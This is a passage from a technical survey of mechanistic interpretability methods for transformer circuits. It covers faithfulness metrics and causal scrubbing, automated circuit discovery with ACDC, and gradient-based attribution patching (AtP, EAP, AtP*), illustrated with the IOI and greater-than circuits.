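*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) similarly warns that faithfulness measures how much performance a circuit can support, not how much the intact model depends on it. It adds a score called "kill", which reaches 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as patching every component under consideration. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports an example of this difference in Llama-3B, an open model from Meta. With all other heads set to zero, a comparison set of heads preserved accuracy better than the proposed circuit in several languages, but removing that set did much less damage than removing the circuit. Evidently, keeping a set of heads can preserve accuracy just because the ablation has silenced other heads that interfere.

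### Testing what the parts compute

These measures test which parts belong in a circuit, but not what those parts do. The IOI circuit would still score 87% if the S-Inhibition Heads carried something quite different from the repeated name and its position. *Causal Scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues published in 2022, describes a way to test which parts belong and what they do at the same time. It came from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Wang and colleagues did their work on IOI.

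The researcher first states what each important part of the network represents. In one example, a network receives three numbers. Component A supposedly represents whether the first is greater than 3, B whether the second is, and D whether at least one of them is. A fourth component, C, supposedly doesn't matter. If this is right, certain replacements should leave the network's performance intact. When the input is 5, 6, 7, we can give A the activation it has for 8, 0, 4, because 8 is also greater than 3. We can give C its activation for any input.

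Causal scrubbing makes as many of the permitted replacements as possible in one run. It works backwards from the output, each time choosing at random among the inputs that should be equivalent. As *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out, this intervenes on every connection in the network, including those inside the circuit, which an ordinary faithfulness test does not alter. The score is 100% if the scrubbed network's average loss equals the original's, and 0% if it is as high as when the correct answers are shuffled.

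Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses balances. A hypothesis about what three heads compute and where two of them get their information recovered 88% of performance. Adding details about the third head reduced this to 72%, since a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements. For induction heads in a two-layer model, the minimal hypothesis, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tested, recovered 35%. Revising it to let the heads match three consecutive tokens and to include several other routes raised this to 86%.

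The computation needed for causal scrubbing grows quickly with the size of the hypothesis. Every path gets its own copy of the input, as in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' tests of whole paths, and Conmy and colleagues note that each of the exponentially many paths needs part of a run of the model. Testing the full hypothesis about parentheses involved combining up to 51 different inputs to produce one output. The dataset may also lack suitable replacements, for example when a hypothesis only permits swaps between texts with the same names in the same places.

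Redwood Research also applied causal scrubbing to IOI. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote both papers, has called the results "mediocre" and said that negative results from causal scrubbing led the group to abandon interpretability research a few months later. Shlegeris thinks that nobody has yet produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size, and that other researchers have little incentive to use a test that makes their explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that explanations of small models that do modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

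*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reported similar difficulties in models trained to have few connections. The models' circuits did well under mean ablation but were not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks even causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three formal frameworks, and full causal abstraction, the approach behind Geiger and colleagues' interchange interventions, as the most stringent.

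A false hypothesis can also pass. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of a program that should add up a list of numbers but always answers 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last number, which is either 1 or −1. Replacing that number with 1 or −1 at random makes the answer right a quarter of the time, 4 too high another quarter of the time, and still 2 too high the other half. The average error is 2 before and after, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score. Checking the error on individual inputs would have exposed the problem.

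### Six choices behind one score

A circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that define an ablation test. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares made all the same choices.

| Choice | Options | IOI | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | layers, heads, neurons or learned features | heads | heads and MLP layers |
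| Component type | nodes, edges or whole paths | nodes | paths |
| Replacement value | zero, mean, noise or another prompt's value | mean | another prompt's value |
| Token positions | all or specific ones | specific ones | all |
| Direction | corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one | corrupt | corrupt |
| Set | the circuit or everything outside it | everything outside | everything outside |

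The result we expect from a good circuit depends on the direction of patching and which components we patch. If we corrupt everything outside the circuit in a clean run, performance should remain high. If we restore only the circuit's activations in a corrupted run, performance should recover. Both procedures seem to test whether the circuit is enough for the task, but only the first rules out contributions from the rest of the model. In the second, the restored activations can also pass through components outside the circuit on their way to the output.

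The original IOI test also didn't match the circuit it was testing. Wang and colleagues specified which heads feed which, so their circuit is a set of edges, but they tested it by ablating heads. This left all connections between the circuit's heads intact, including those that aren't part of the circuit. For example, a Previous Token Head could send information directly to a Name Mover, although the circuit contains no such edge.

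When Miller and colleagues instead ablated every edge outside the circuit, the score rose substantially. At the token positions the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%, meaning the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model does. Taking replacement values from individual prompts gave lower scores than using means, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also consistently lowered the scores. Miller and colleagues think a score above 100% or below 0% would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in their circuit and might have led them to choose different edges.

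Smaller details also affected the scores, which were higher when the repeated name came first in the opening pair and when more prompts were used to compute the means. Wang and colleagues' minimality table lists a logit difference of 2.62 for the complete circuit, which would be 74% of the model's, not the 87% they report. A difference in details like these might explain the discrepancy.

The score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100% if we average first, as Wang and colleagues did. If we divide first, the two prompts score 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Dividing first also gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit.

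The difference arises because the circuit matches the model better on some prompts than on others. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and some outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's logit difference was close to zero. The circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The same kind of cancellation can let a false hypothesis pass causal scrubbing, and Miller and colleagues encourage researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

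### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, so a set of prompts alone doesn't determine a best circuit. Their clearest example comes from Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a transformer's weights, so researchers know exactly how the model works. One such model computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. An edge from the input to its only working attention head carries information the model needs, but that information is just each token's position.

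The edge carries positions, which are the same for every prompt of a given length. Replacing its value with one from another prompt changes nothing that matters, so under that test the edge isn't part of the circuit. Setting the value to zero destroys the positions, so zero ablation puts the edge in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues tested three automatic search methods that used values from other prompts, but compared the results with the circuit defined by zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, all three methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

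For IOI, likewise, zero ablation suits researchers who want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, while mean ablation suits those who only want to know how the model picks the right name.

Pythia-2.8B was also tested on identifying which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean ablation of the whole model gave about 33% accuracy, as expected from guessing. Replacing the activations with values from prompts about athletes in other sports gave 0%, because those values favoured a wrong answer. The proposed circuit also scored 0% with these replacement values. This doesn't refute the original researchers, who were trying to find where the model retrieves the sport, not to isolate a complete circuit.

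It is also hard to say which replacement value makes the test harder. The IOI circuit scored lower with values from other prompts than with means. But the researchers who trained the weight-sparse models found that patching in values from other prompts made good scores much easier to get than using means did, and produced less satisfying circuits.

These findings cast more doubt on the IOI circuit's 87% faithfulness score than on the circuit itself. Much of the evidence about what the heads do doesn't depend on a faithfulness score, including the Name Movers' copy scores and the experiments on the S-Inhibition Heads' signals.

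The claim that the circuit "explains 87% of the behaviour" is much weaker, because it means little without the details of the test. The edge-level score is also a problem for the circuit as a complete account. If cutting every edge outside the circuit makes the model favour the right name more strongly, some of those edges must normally reduce that preference. Not all six choices are a matter of preference. Miller and colleagues say that a circuit specified by edges and token positions should be tested using both. But replacing activations with zeros tests something different from replacing them with means, so researchers can reasonably do either if they say what they are testing.

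### Statistical tests on six circuits

A faithfulness score is also hard to interpret without something to compare it with. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two came from Tracr models, where the right circuit is known. The other four were the IOI circuit, Conmy and colleagues' simplified version of the greater-than circuit, and two circuits from small attention-only models, one for induction and one for completing variable names in Python documentation.

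Each test starts from a null hypothesis, a default assumption that researchers reject only if the data would be unlikely if that assumption were true. In the three strictest tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal in some respect, so a circuit passes if researchers can't reject that hypothesis.

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to do better than the other. The researchers allowed the circuit's chance to be anywhere from 40% to 60%.
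- **Independence:** once the circuit is knocked out, the remaining model's score on a prompt is unrelated to the full model's score on it.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit changes its score more than removing an irrelevant edge does, over 90% of the time. To get irrelevant edges, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed one of the new edges.

| Test | Tracr (both) | Induction | Python documentation | IOI | Greater-than |
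|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Independence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |

The IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three tests. The documentation circuit passed the minimality test, but that result is doubtful because, according to the paper's appendix, fewer than half of the circuit's edges had significantly more effect than the irrelevant ones.

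The IOI circuit did better than the model on 24% of prompts, a higher share than any of the other three circuits from trained models. But the tests are demanding in ways that are not always useful. A circuit that kept 99% of the logit difference on every prompt would fail the equivalence test completely because it would never do better than the model, while a circuit with large errors in both directions could pass. A circuit can also fail the independence test if even a little relevant information remains in the rest of the model. Passing is only weak evidence, since Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests fail to detect a real difference.

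The failures on minimality are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, and about 20% of the IOI circuit's, without changing faithfulness much. As they removed more edges from the IOI circuit, its faithfulness sometimes rose and sometimes fell, which they attribute to parts such as the negative heads.

Shi and colleagues also found that the IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. This result is less surprising given that a random circuit of that size can still lack an edge the task requires, but it does rule out chance as the explanation for the circuits' scores. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a similar check on their 75 circuits, and each did better than all 100 random sets of edges of the same size.

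Shi and colleagues found that knocking out any of the four circuits from trained models did significantly more damage than knocking out random edges outside the circuit. For IOI and greater-than, however, knocking out the circuit alone did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This happened when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts but not when they were zeros, so Shi and colleagues warn against judging a circuit only by the damage its removal causes.

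## What does a full search cost, and what did the first automation achieve?

Researchers traced the IOI and greater-than circuits by hand, deciding after each round of patching where to look next. An alternative is to patch every edge in the model and keep the ones that matter. This is feasible for GPT-2 small, but the computation required grows quickly as models get larger or are divided into finer parts.

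### Counting the forward passes

Each patch needs at least one forward pass, meaning one run of the model from input to logits, for every pair of prompts. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by the count of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Testing each one on 200 pairs of prompts therefore takes

32,491 × 200 = 6,498,200 forward passes.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, timed an automatic search of this kind on IOI. With 200 prompts, it took 18,783 seconds (a little over five hours) on one H100, a data-centre GPU, or about 3 milliseconds per edge per prompt. With 400 prompts, it took 40,759 seconds, slightly more than twice as long.

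The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, because every component can receive input from all the earlier ones. If GPT-2 small had 24 layers instead of 12, it would have 134,245 edges, about four times as many. Each pass would also take about twice as long, so the whole search would take around eight times as long. CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model from Meta, has 3.88 million edges. However, a model with more parameters can have fewer edges. In the coarser graphs that Bayat Makou and colleagues use, Pythia-1B has 10,009 edges and the smaller Pythia-410M has 80,581, because the larger model has fewer layers and heads.

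Searching over smaller components takes even longer. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt, treating each neuron at each position as a separate node. Even at an optimistic 100 forward passes a second, patching them one at a time would take about ten months for a single pair of prompts.

Searching by hand needs far less computation. In the IOI study, one round of path patching tested the effect of at most 144 heads on a chosen receiver, with two new runs per head and prompt pair. For 200 pairs, that is 57,600 passes, or about three minutes at the speed Bhaskar and colleagues measured. Most of the time goes to the researcher's work, which includes reading the results, choosing the next receiver, looking at attention patterns and often writing new prompts before the next round.

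### The part that ACDC automates

Arthur Conmy worked on the IOI paper and turned to automating the search soon afterwards, as Conmy explained in *Automatic patching for discovering circuits*, an early blog post. The eventual paper by Conmy and colleagues begins by setting out a workflow that several earlier circuit studies had followed:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it, and a metric.
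2. Choose how finely to divide the model, which fixes the graph.
3. Patch repeatedly, removing as many unnecessary components and connections as possible.

Their algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), automates only the third step. Researchers still have to choose the task and the graph, and work out what the surviving parts do.

ACDC judges a subgraph by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(*t*) is the full model's probability for token *t*, and Q(*t*) is the subgraph's, then

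KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(*t*) · ln(P(*t*) / Q(*t*)), summed over every token in the vocabulary.

The result is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 80% and "John" 20%, while the subgraph gives them 60% and 40%. The divergence is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. Unlike logit difference, the divergence works for any next-token task because it doesn't require a specified right and wrong answer.

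The algorithm itself is short:

1. Start with the whole graph, and order its nodes from output to input.
2. Take the next node, and go through the edges that lead into it, starting with those from the latest layers.
3. Remove one edge by giving it its value from the corrupted prompt. Edges removed earlier stay corrupted too.
4. Measure the KL divergence from the full model. If it has risen by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
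5. Continue until every edge has had its turn.

Once a head has no outgoing edges left, nothing it receives can reach the output, so its incoming edges are removed too.

### Four edges, two answers

Imagine a model in which heads A and B both read the input and both write to the output, giving four edges. Either head can do nearly all the work alone. Cutting off one of them raises the divergence to 0.02, while cutting off both raises it to 1. With a threshold of 0.1, and A's edge to the output first in line, ACDC proceeds like this:

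| Edge tested | Divergence before | Divergence without the edge | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to output | 0 | 0.02 | remove |
| B to output | 0.02 | 1 | keep |
| input to A | 0.02 | 0.02 | remove |
| input to B | 0.02 | 1 | keep |

The search returns a circuit that runs through B. If B's edge to the output had come first in the search order, the circuit would have run through A instead. The two circuits are equally faithful, and neither shows that the model has a backup path. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the same concern about backup heads. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would keep all four edges.

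Testing edges in sequence is still better than scoring each one separately in the intact model. There, removing any one of these edges worsens the score by only 0.02, so a researcher who dropped every edge with an effect below 0.1 would have no circuit left.

Order matters in real models too. On a small model with induction heads, Conmy and colleagues got better results by going through each layer's heads in increasing numerical order instead of their usual decreasing order.

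The threshold also limits the damage from each removal, not the total. Bayat Makou and colleagues used thresholds between 0.00025 and 0.0016 on a copying task in Pythia models, and the circuits they used to choose those thresholds had divergences of 0.24 to 0.50 because thousands of individually negligible losses had added up. Moving to the next threshold up or down in their sweep changed the size of the circuit by a factor of two or three.

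### Quadratic, not exponential

ACDC tests each edge at most once, so the number of forward passes it needs grows in proportion to the number of edges, as Bhaskar and colleagues say, and therefore roughly with the square of the number of nodes. GPT-2 small's coarser graph, with 158 nodes, needs at most 11,611 tests. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) wrongly states that the number of passes grows exponentially with the number of nodes. If it doubled with every node, this graph would need about 4 × 10⁴⁷ tests, too many for anyone to have run ACDC on GPT-2.

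The error doesn't affect the paper's main comparison, in which a gradient-based method needs a fixed number of passes and recovers the hand-found circuits better overall.

The number of checks does grow exponentially when the problem is to find the smallest faithful circuit by testing every possible subgraph. A graph with 32,491 edges has 2³²⁴⁹¹ subgraphs, a number with 9,781 digits. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes the search for a minimal circuit as intractable. ACDC avoids this search by making one decision per edge and never revisiting it, so it can't guarantee that its circuit is the smallest.

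Quadratic growth is still a serious obstacle. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours to study 75 circuits in models of at most 1.4 billion parameters. *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes each pass faster by keeping full numerical precision only for the head under test and running the rest of the model at lower precision. This cut an IOI search in GPT-2 from 99 minutes to 21, without reducing the number of tests. *MechRL* (2026) still removes edges one after another, but it starts from an already thinned graph and trains a policy to choose which edges to remove.

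### What it found in the two circuits

ACDC's best-known result is on the greater-than task. Conmy and colleagues ran it on 100 prompts with a threshold of 0.01585, using probability difference instead of KL divergence as the metric. ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

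That precision is impressive, but ACDC recovered only about a quarter of the 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version of the hand-found circuit. Some of the omissions are probably correct, because Shi and colleagues later removed about half of that circuit's edges with little effect.

For IOI, the researchers used 50 prompts from a single template and didn't separate queries, keys and values, which brought the run down to eight minutes on an A100 GPU. At a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads. All nine belong to the 26-head circuit, and they suffice for the task, but they come from only three of its seven classes. The Negative Name Movers were missing. (The paper's appendix contradicts itself on whether the nine include any Previous Token Heads.)

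At a much lower threshold, 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 edges. The resulting circuit included the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, and Previous Token Heads, but also heads such as 9.2 and 11.11 that the IOI study had not identified. No threshold kept all the known heads while excluding the others.

With logit difference as the metric, ACDC didn't find the negative heads at any threshold. Removing a head that works against the right answer raises the logit difference, and the algorithm counts that as an improvement. Some of the resulting IOI subgraphs had logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model on the same prompts. With KL divergence as the metric, removing a negative head worsens the score, but evidently by too little for ACDC to detect the head at ordinary thresholds.

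### Scoring against hand-found circuits

To compare ACDC with other methods, Conmy and colleagues treated each hand-found circuit as correct, though such circuits have errors. The true-positive rate is the share of the hand-found circuit's edges that a method finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it includes. The greater-than run above has a true-positive rate of 26% and a false-positive rate of zero.

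A looser threshold raises both the true-positive and false-positive rates. Plotting one against the other across many thresholds gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it summarises the method's performance. An area of 1 means that some threshold separates the circuit's edges perfectly from the rest, and random guessing gives about 0.5. Because circuits are so sparse, a method can have a high area and still include many wrong edges. On the greater-than task, a false-positive rate of 1% would add more than 320 wrong edges to a circuit of 262.

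Conmy and colleagues adapted two existing methods for the comparison:

- **Subnetwork Probing (SP)** gives each component a mask value *m* between 0 and 1, and replaces its activation with *m* · clean + (1 − *m*) · corrupted. It adjusts all the masks together by gradient descent, trading closeness to the full model against the number of components kept, and finally rounds each mask to 0 or 1.
- **Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP)** uses gradients to estimate how much the metric would change if each component took its corrupted value. It ranks the components by this estimate and keeps the top *k*.

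Both methods select nodes, so the researchers counted every edge between two selected nodes as part of the result. The areas in the table are from runs that took replacement values from corrupted prompts. The researchers optimised KL divergence for the three language-model circuits and a squared-error measure for the two compiled Tracr programs.

| Circuit | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
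| Greater-than | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Tracr, proportion of x's | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tracr, reversing a list | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.58 |

ACDC scored highest on all three language-model circuits, even when Conmy and colleagues scored nodes instead of edges, which is fairer to the other two methods. They also report that ACDC won on list reversal, but their table shows HISP well ahead. The poor Tracr scores come largely from the ablation mismatch that Miller and colleagues identified. When Conmy and colleagues patched with zeros, ACDC scored a perfect 1 on both Tracr programs.

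### How fragile the lead is

The same change that fixed the Tracr results hurt ACDC on the language models, and so did optimising each task's own metric.

| ACDC's area under the curve | KL, corrupted prompts | Task metric, corrupted prompts | KL, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Greater-than | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

On IOI, HISP stayed between 0.79 and 0.84 in all three settings and beat ACDC in two of them. The 68-edge result used the task metric, which gave ACDC an area of only 0.46 on greater-than across all thresholds. That result shows what ACDC can do at a good setting, but a researcher studying a new task has no known circuit to compare against when looking for one.

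The matter is still unsettled after later measurements. The 2025 PAHQ paper by Wang and colleagues reports an area of 0.97 for ordinary ACDC on IOI with the task metric, whereas Conmy and colleagues got 0.59. Differences between the two set-ups presumably explain the gap, but it is far larger than most differences between methods.

Conmy and colleagues also ran two checks that don't need a reference circuit. They built a tiny transformer whose MLP layer computes an OR of two heads. ACDC found one of the heads, SP found one along with some irrelevant nodes, and HISP found neither. They then scrambled the weights of trained models, which left no real mechanism to find, and tested whether each method could still reproduce the original model's behaviour. With zero ablation, SP and HISP made some progress on the scrambled induction model, which suggests they are somewhat more likely than ACDC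 to find circuits that don't exist.

The Python documentation task shows that the answer keys themselves can be flawed. The full model, a small one with four attention layers, has an average logit difference of 0.48 in favour of the right variable name. ACDC found a 34-edge circuit that closely resembles the 37-edge one assembled by hand, and its area of 0.98 is the highest in the comparison. But when run alone, the hand-found circuit has a logit difference of −1.6 and ACDC's has −1.7, so both give a wrong name the higher logit. When ACDC optimised logit difference instead, it kept 98 edges, and the resulting circuit had a logit difference of 0.32 and a lower KL divergence than either of the smaller circuits.

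## How do gradients stand in for patching?

ACDC has to rerun the model for every edge because it measures each edge's effect directly. Estimating the effects with calculus takes less computation. Backpropagation, the calculation used to train neural networks, works backwards from the output to find its slope with respect to every internal value. Multiplying an activation's slope by the distance a patch would move it predicts the patch's effect without running the patch. One backward pass gives all the slopes, so the number of passes no longer depends on how many components the model has.

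### From patches to slopes

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced the method in a write-up of an unfinished project from the AI company Anthropic. Let L(*a*) be the metric when one component takes the value *a* in the clean run and later layers respond as usual. If *a* is the component's clean value and *a*′ its corrupted one, a Taylor expansion gives

L(*a*′) = L(*a*) + (*a*′ − *a*) · ∇L(*a*) + ½ (*a*′ − *a*)ᵀ H (*a*′ − *a*) + …

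The gradient ∇L(*a*) lists the slope for each number in the activation, and H contains the second derivatives, which describe how those slopes change. Attribution patching (AtP) keeps only the gradient term:

estimated effect = (*a*′ − *a*) · ∇L(*a*).

Suppose a head's output has three numbers. The patch would change them by 0.5, −0.2 and 0, and the corresponding slopes are −2, 1 and 4. Multiplying each change by its slope and adding the products gives an estimated effect of −1 − 0.2 + 0 = −1.2.

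The procedure takes two forward passes, which store the activations on the clean and corrupted prompts, and one backward pass from the metric on the clean prompt. The rest is subtraction and multiplication. This version estimates the effect of noising. Nanda estimated the effect of denoising instead, by taking the gradient on the corrupted prompt.

In GPT-2 XL, patching each of the 1,200 heads at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, a speed-up of about 30,000 times. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would patch whole heads first and split only the important ones by position.

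The estimates also add up within a layer, so an MLP layer's score is the sum of its neurons' scores, and an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. Scores from different layers do not add up this way, because an early head's score already includes its effects through later layers.

Nanda compared the estimates with real patches on IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. They agreed well for the outputs of heads and of most layers, and for queries, keys, values and attention patterns, but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. A linear approximation works best for small changes, and because of layer normalisation, what matters is a change's size relative to the rest of the stream. One head's output is a small part of the stream, but replacing the whole stream is a large change. The first MLP layer acts as an extended embedding, and there may be nothing meaningful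 halfway between the embeddings of two names.

Nanda recommends the method for generating hypotheses, which researchers can then check with real patches. A false alarm does little harm in this use, but researchers may never check a component that the method misses.

### Scoring every edge

Syed and colleagues extended the method to edges and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the score is

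score(*u*, *v*) = (*z*′_u − *z*_u) · ∂L/∂(input of *v*),

where *z*_u and *z*′_u are the clean and corrupted outputs of *u*. The input of *v* is a plain sum of earlier outputs, so changing any term by some amount changes the input by the same amount. All the edges into the query of head 9.6 therefore share one gradient, and a single backward pass is enough for the whole graph. With 200 pairs of prompts, EAP needs 400 forward and 200 backward passes, compared with about 6.5 million forward passes for patching each edge of GPT-2 small.

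EAP then ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top *k*. Syed and colleagues compared the results with hand-found circuits using ROC curves, as Conmy and colleagues had done for ACDC. EAP had the largest area under the curve on IOI and greater-than, but ACDC with KL divergence did better on the Python documentation task.

On IOI, only six edges outside the circuit found by hand had an absolute score above 0.25. Scores also had the expected signs for the last heads in the circuit. Edges from the Name Movers mostly had negative scores, because corrupting them lowers the logit difference, and edges from the Negative Name Movers mostly had positive scores. Scores for edges from the Induction, S-Inhibition and other earlier heads were centred on zero.

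### Good rankings from poor estimates

EAP's scores don't closely match the effects of real patches, which makes its success harder to explain. Syed and colleagues compared the two on the Python documentation task, where the model is small enough to patch every edge. A straight line relating EAP's scores to the real effects accounted for only 27% of the variation (R² = 0.27). The line's slope was 0.53, which the researchers took to mean that EAP overestimated effects by about a factor of two.

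EAP can do well partly because a ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so EAP can misjudge the size of every effect and still rank most of the circuit's edges above the others. The methods also differ in more than accuracy, since ACDC removes edges in sequence and measures each one in an already damaged model, while EAP scores every edge in the intact model. Syed and colleagues found that patching each edge separately in GPT-2 small would take too much compute, so we can't tell from their IOI and greater-than results whether exact scores would have ranked the edges better than EAP's estimates.

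The researchers examined some of EAP's worst errors and found that all of them were on edges from the model's embeddings. When they moved such an edge gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the logit difference rose steeply at first and then levelled off. EAP uses only the initial slope, so it overestimated the total change. They suspect that a mixture of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model.

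Running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges recovered the hand-found circuit better than EAP alone. This order leaves ACDC far fewer edges to test, and its real patches can correct some of EAP's mistakes.

### Where the slope is zero

EAP can't use KL divergence, the metric that Conmy and colleagues recommended for ACDC. Before any patch, the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and every edge gets a score of zero. Syed and colleagues used logit difference and the other task metrics instead.

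Other metrics can have the same problem at individual components. Consider a unit that applies the sigmoid function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*), which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. Its input is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. The true effect of the patch on its output is

σ(−2) − σ(6) = 0.119 − 0.998 = −0.878 (before rounding the two terms).

At 6 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of only 0.00247. Attribution patching therefore estimates

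(−2 − 6) × 0.00247 = −0.020,

which is about 45 times too small. A researcher ranking components by this score would probably discard one that matters a great deal.

Attention heads behave this way. If only one key changes, the attention weight on its position is a sigmoid function of how well that key matches the query. In this example, the head gives one token 99.8% of its attention on the clean prompt, and the patch would reduce this to 11.9%. The gradient at the clean prompt captures almost none of that drop because the weight is close to its maximum.

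### AtP*: repairing two kinds of miss

Kramár, Lieberum and their co-authors at Google DeepMind developed AtP*, a version of attribution patching, to find components that the original method misses. They tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Their nodes were either MLP neurons or the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads, with a separate node for each token position.

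Saturated attention, as in the sigmoid example, accounted for many of the missed queries and keys. Kramár and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the patched attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what happens afterwards:

estimated effect = (patched weights − clean weights) · ∂L/∂(weights).

In the example, the first factor is now the correct −0.878. Correcting the queries means combining the corrupted queries with the clean keys, which takes about as much computation as the attention part of a normal run. Doing the same for each key separately would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But when one key changes, the attention weights on the other positions keep the same ratios to one another. The researchers used this to reduce the time to the square of the length, so correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

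Gradient estimates can also miss a component because its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate becomes 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

For these cases they propose GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer with the gradient through that layer set to zero, then adds up the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer model, dropping the later layer in this example gives an estimate of 1.0, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping each of the other ten gives 0.01. The combined score is (1.0 + 0 + 10 × 0.01)/11 = 0.1. It equals the true effect only because of the numbers in this example, but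 the component no longer looks negligible.

The evidence for this explanation is reasonable but incomplete. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three badly underestimated neurons in Pythia-12B. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as one would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes.

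### Checking the list, and what it leaves out

Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to decide what to patch. They go down the list from the highest score and measure each node with a real patch, a step they call verification. This takes little compute to expose false positives, but it misses important nodes far down the list. They therefore compare methods by the total number of forward passes needed to compute the scores and then verify all *K* nodes with the largest true effects, which would be just *K* for a perfect ranking.

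On this measure, attribution patching beat every alternative that used only real patches, including patching nodes in random order, in blocks, or in random subsets. Correcting queries and keys brought most of the further improvement for attention nodes. GradDrop helped find some of the last missing nodes, but it needs an extra backward pass for every layer, which increased the compute needed for short searches. When the search had to find only 90% of the top nodes, the remaining misses mattered much less because they involved few nodes.

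The method performed only slightly worse when both prompts were unrelated snippets of text instead of a matched pair. GradDrop helped less when results were averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. The AtP* paper recommends the full AtP* method for a single pair of prompts. For many pairs, it recommends correcting only the queries and keys, and using plain attribution patching for neurons.

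The paper also gives a way to bound the size of any missed effect. The method sets aside the top nodes, patches random subsets of the rest, and compares the average result when a given node is in the subset with the average when it isn't. A statistical test then gives an upper bound on the effect of every remaining node, at a chosen confidence level. In one experiment with the top 1,024 nodes set aside, the method found the largest remaining missed effect fairly early. In another, there was no large missed effect, and the bound kept falling as samples accumulated. The test assumes that the effects of patched nodes roughly add up, so backup heads and other strong interactions could make its results misleading.

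Even a perfect AtP* would have the limits of activation patching, such as underrating any head that has a backup. Kramár and colleagues tested only how well the method ranks nodes, not how accurately it estimates their effects.

### EAP-IG: averaging the slope along the way

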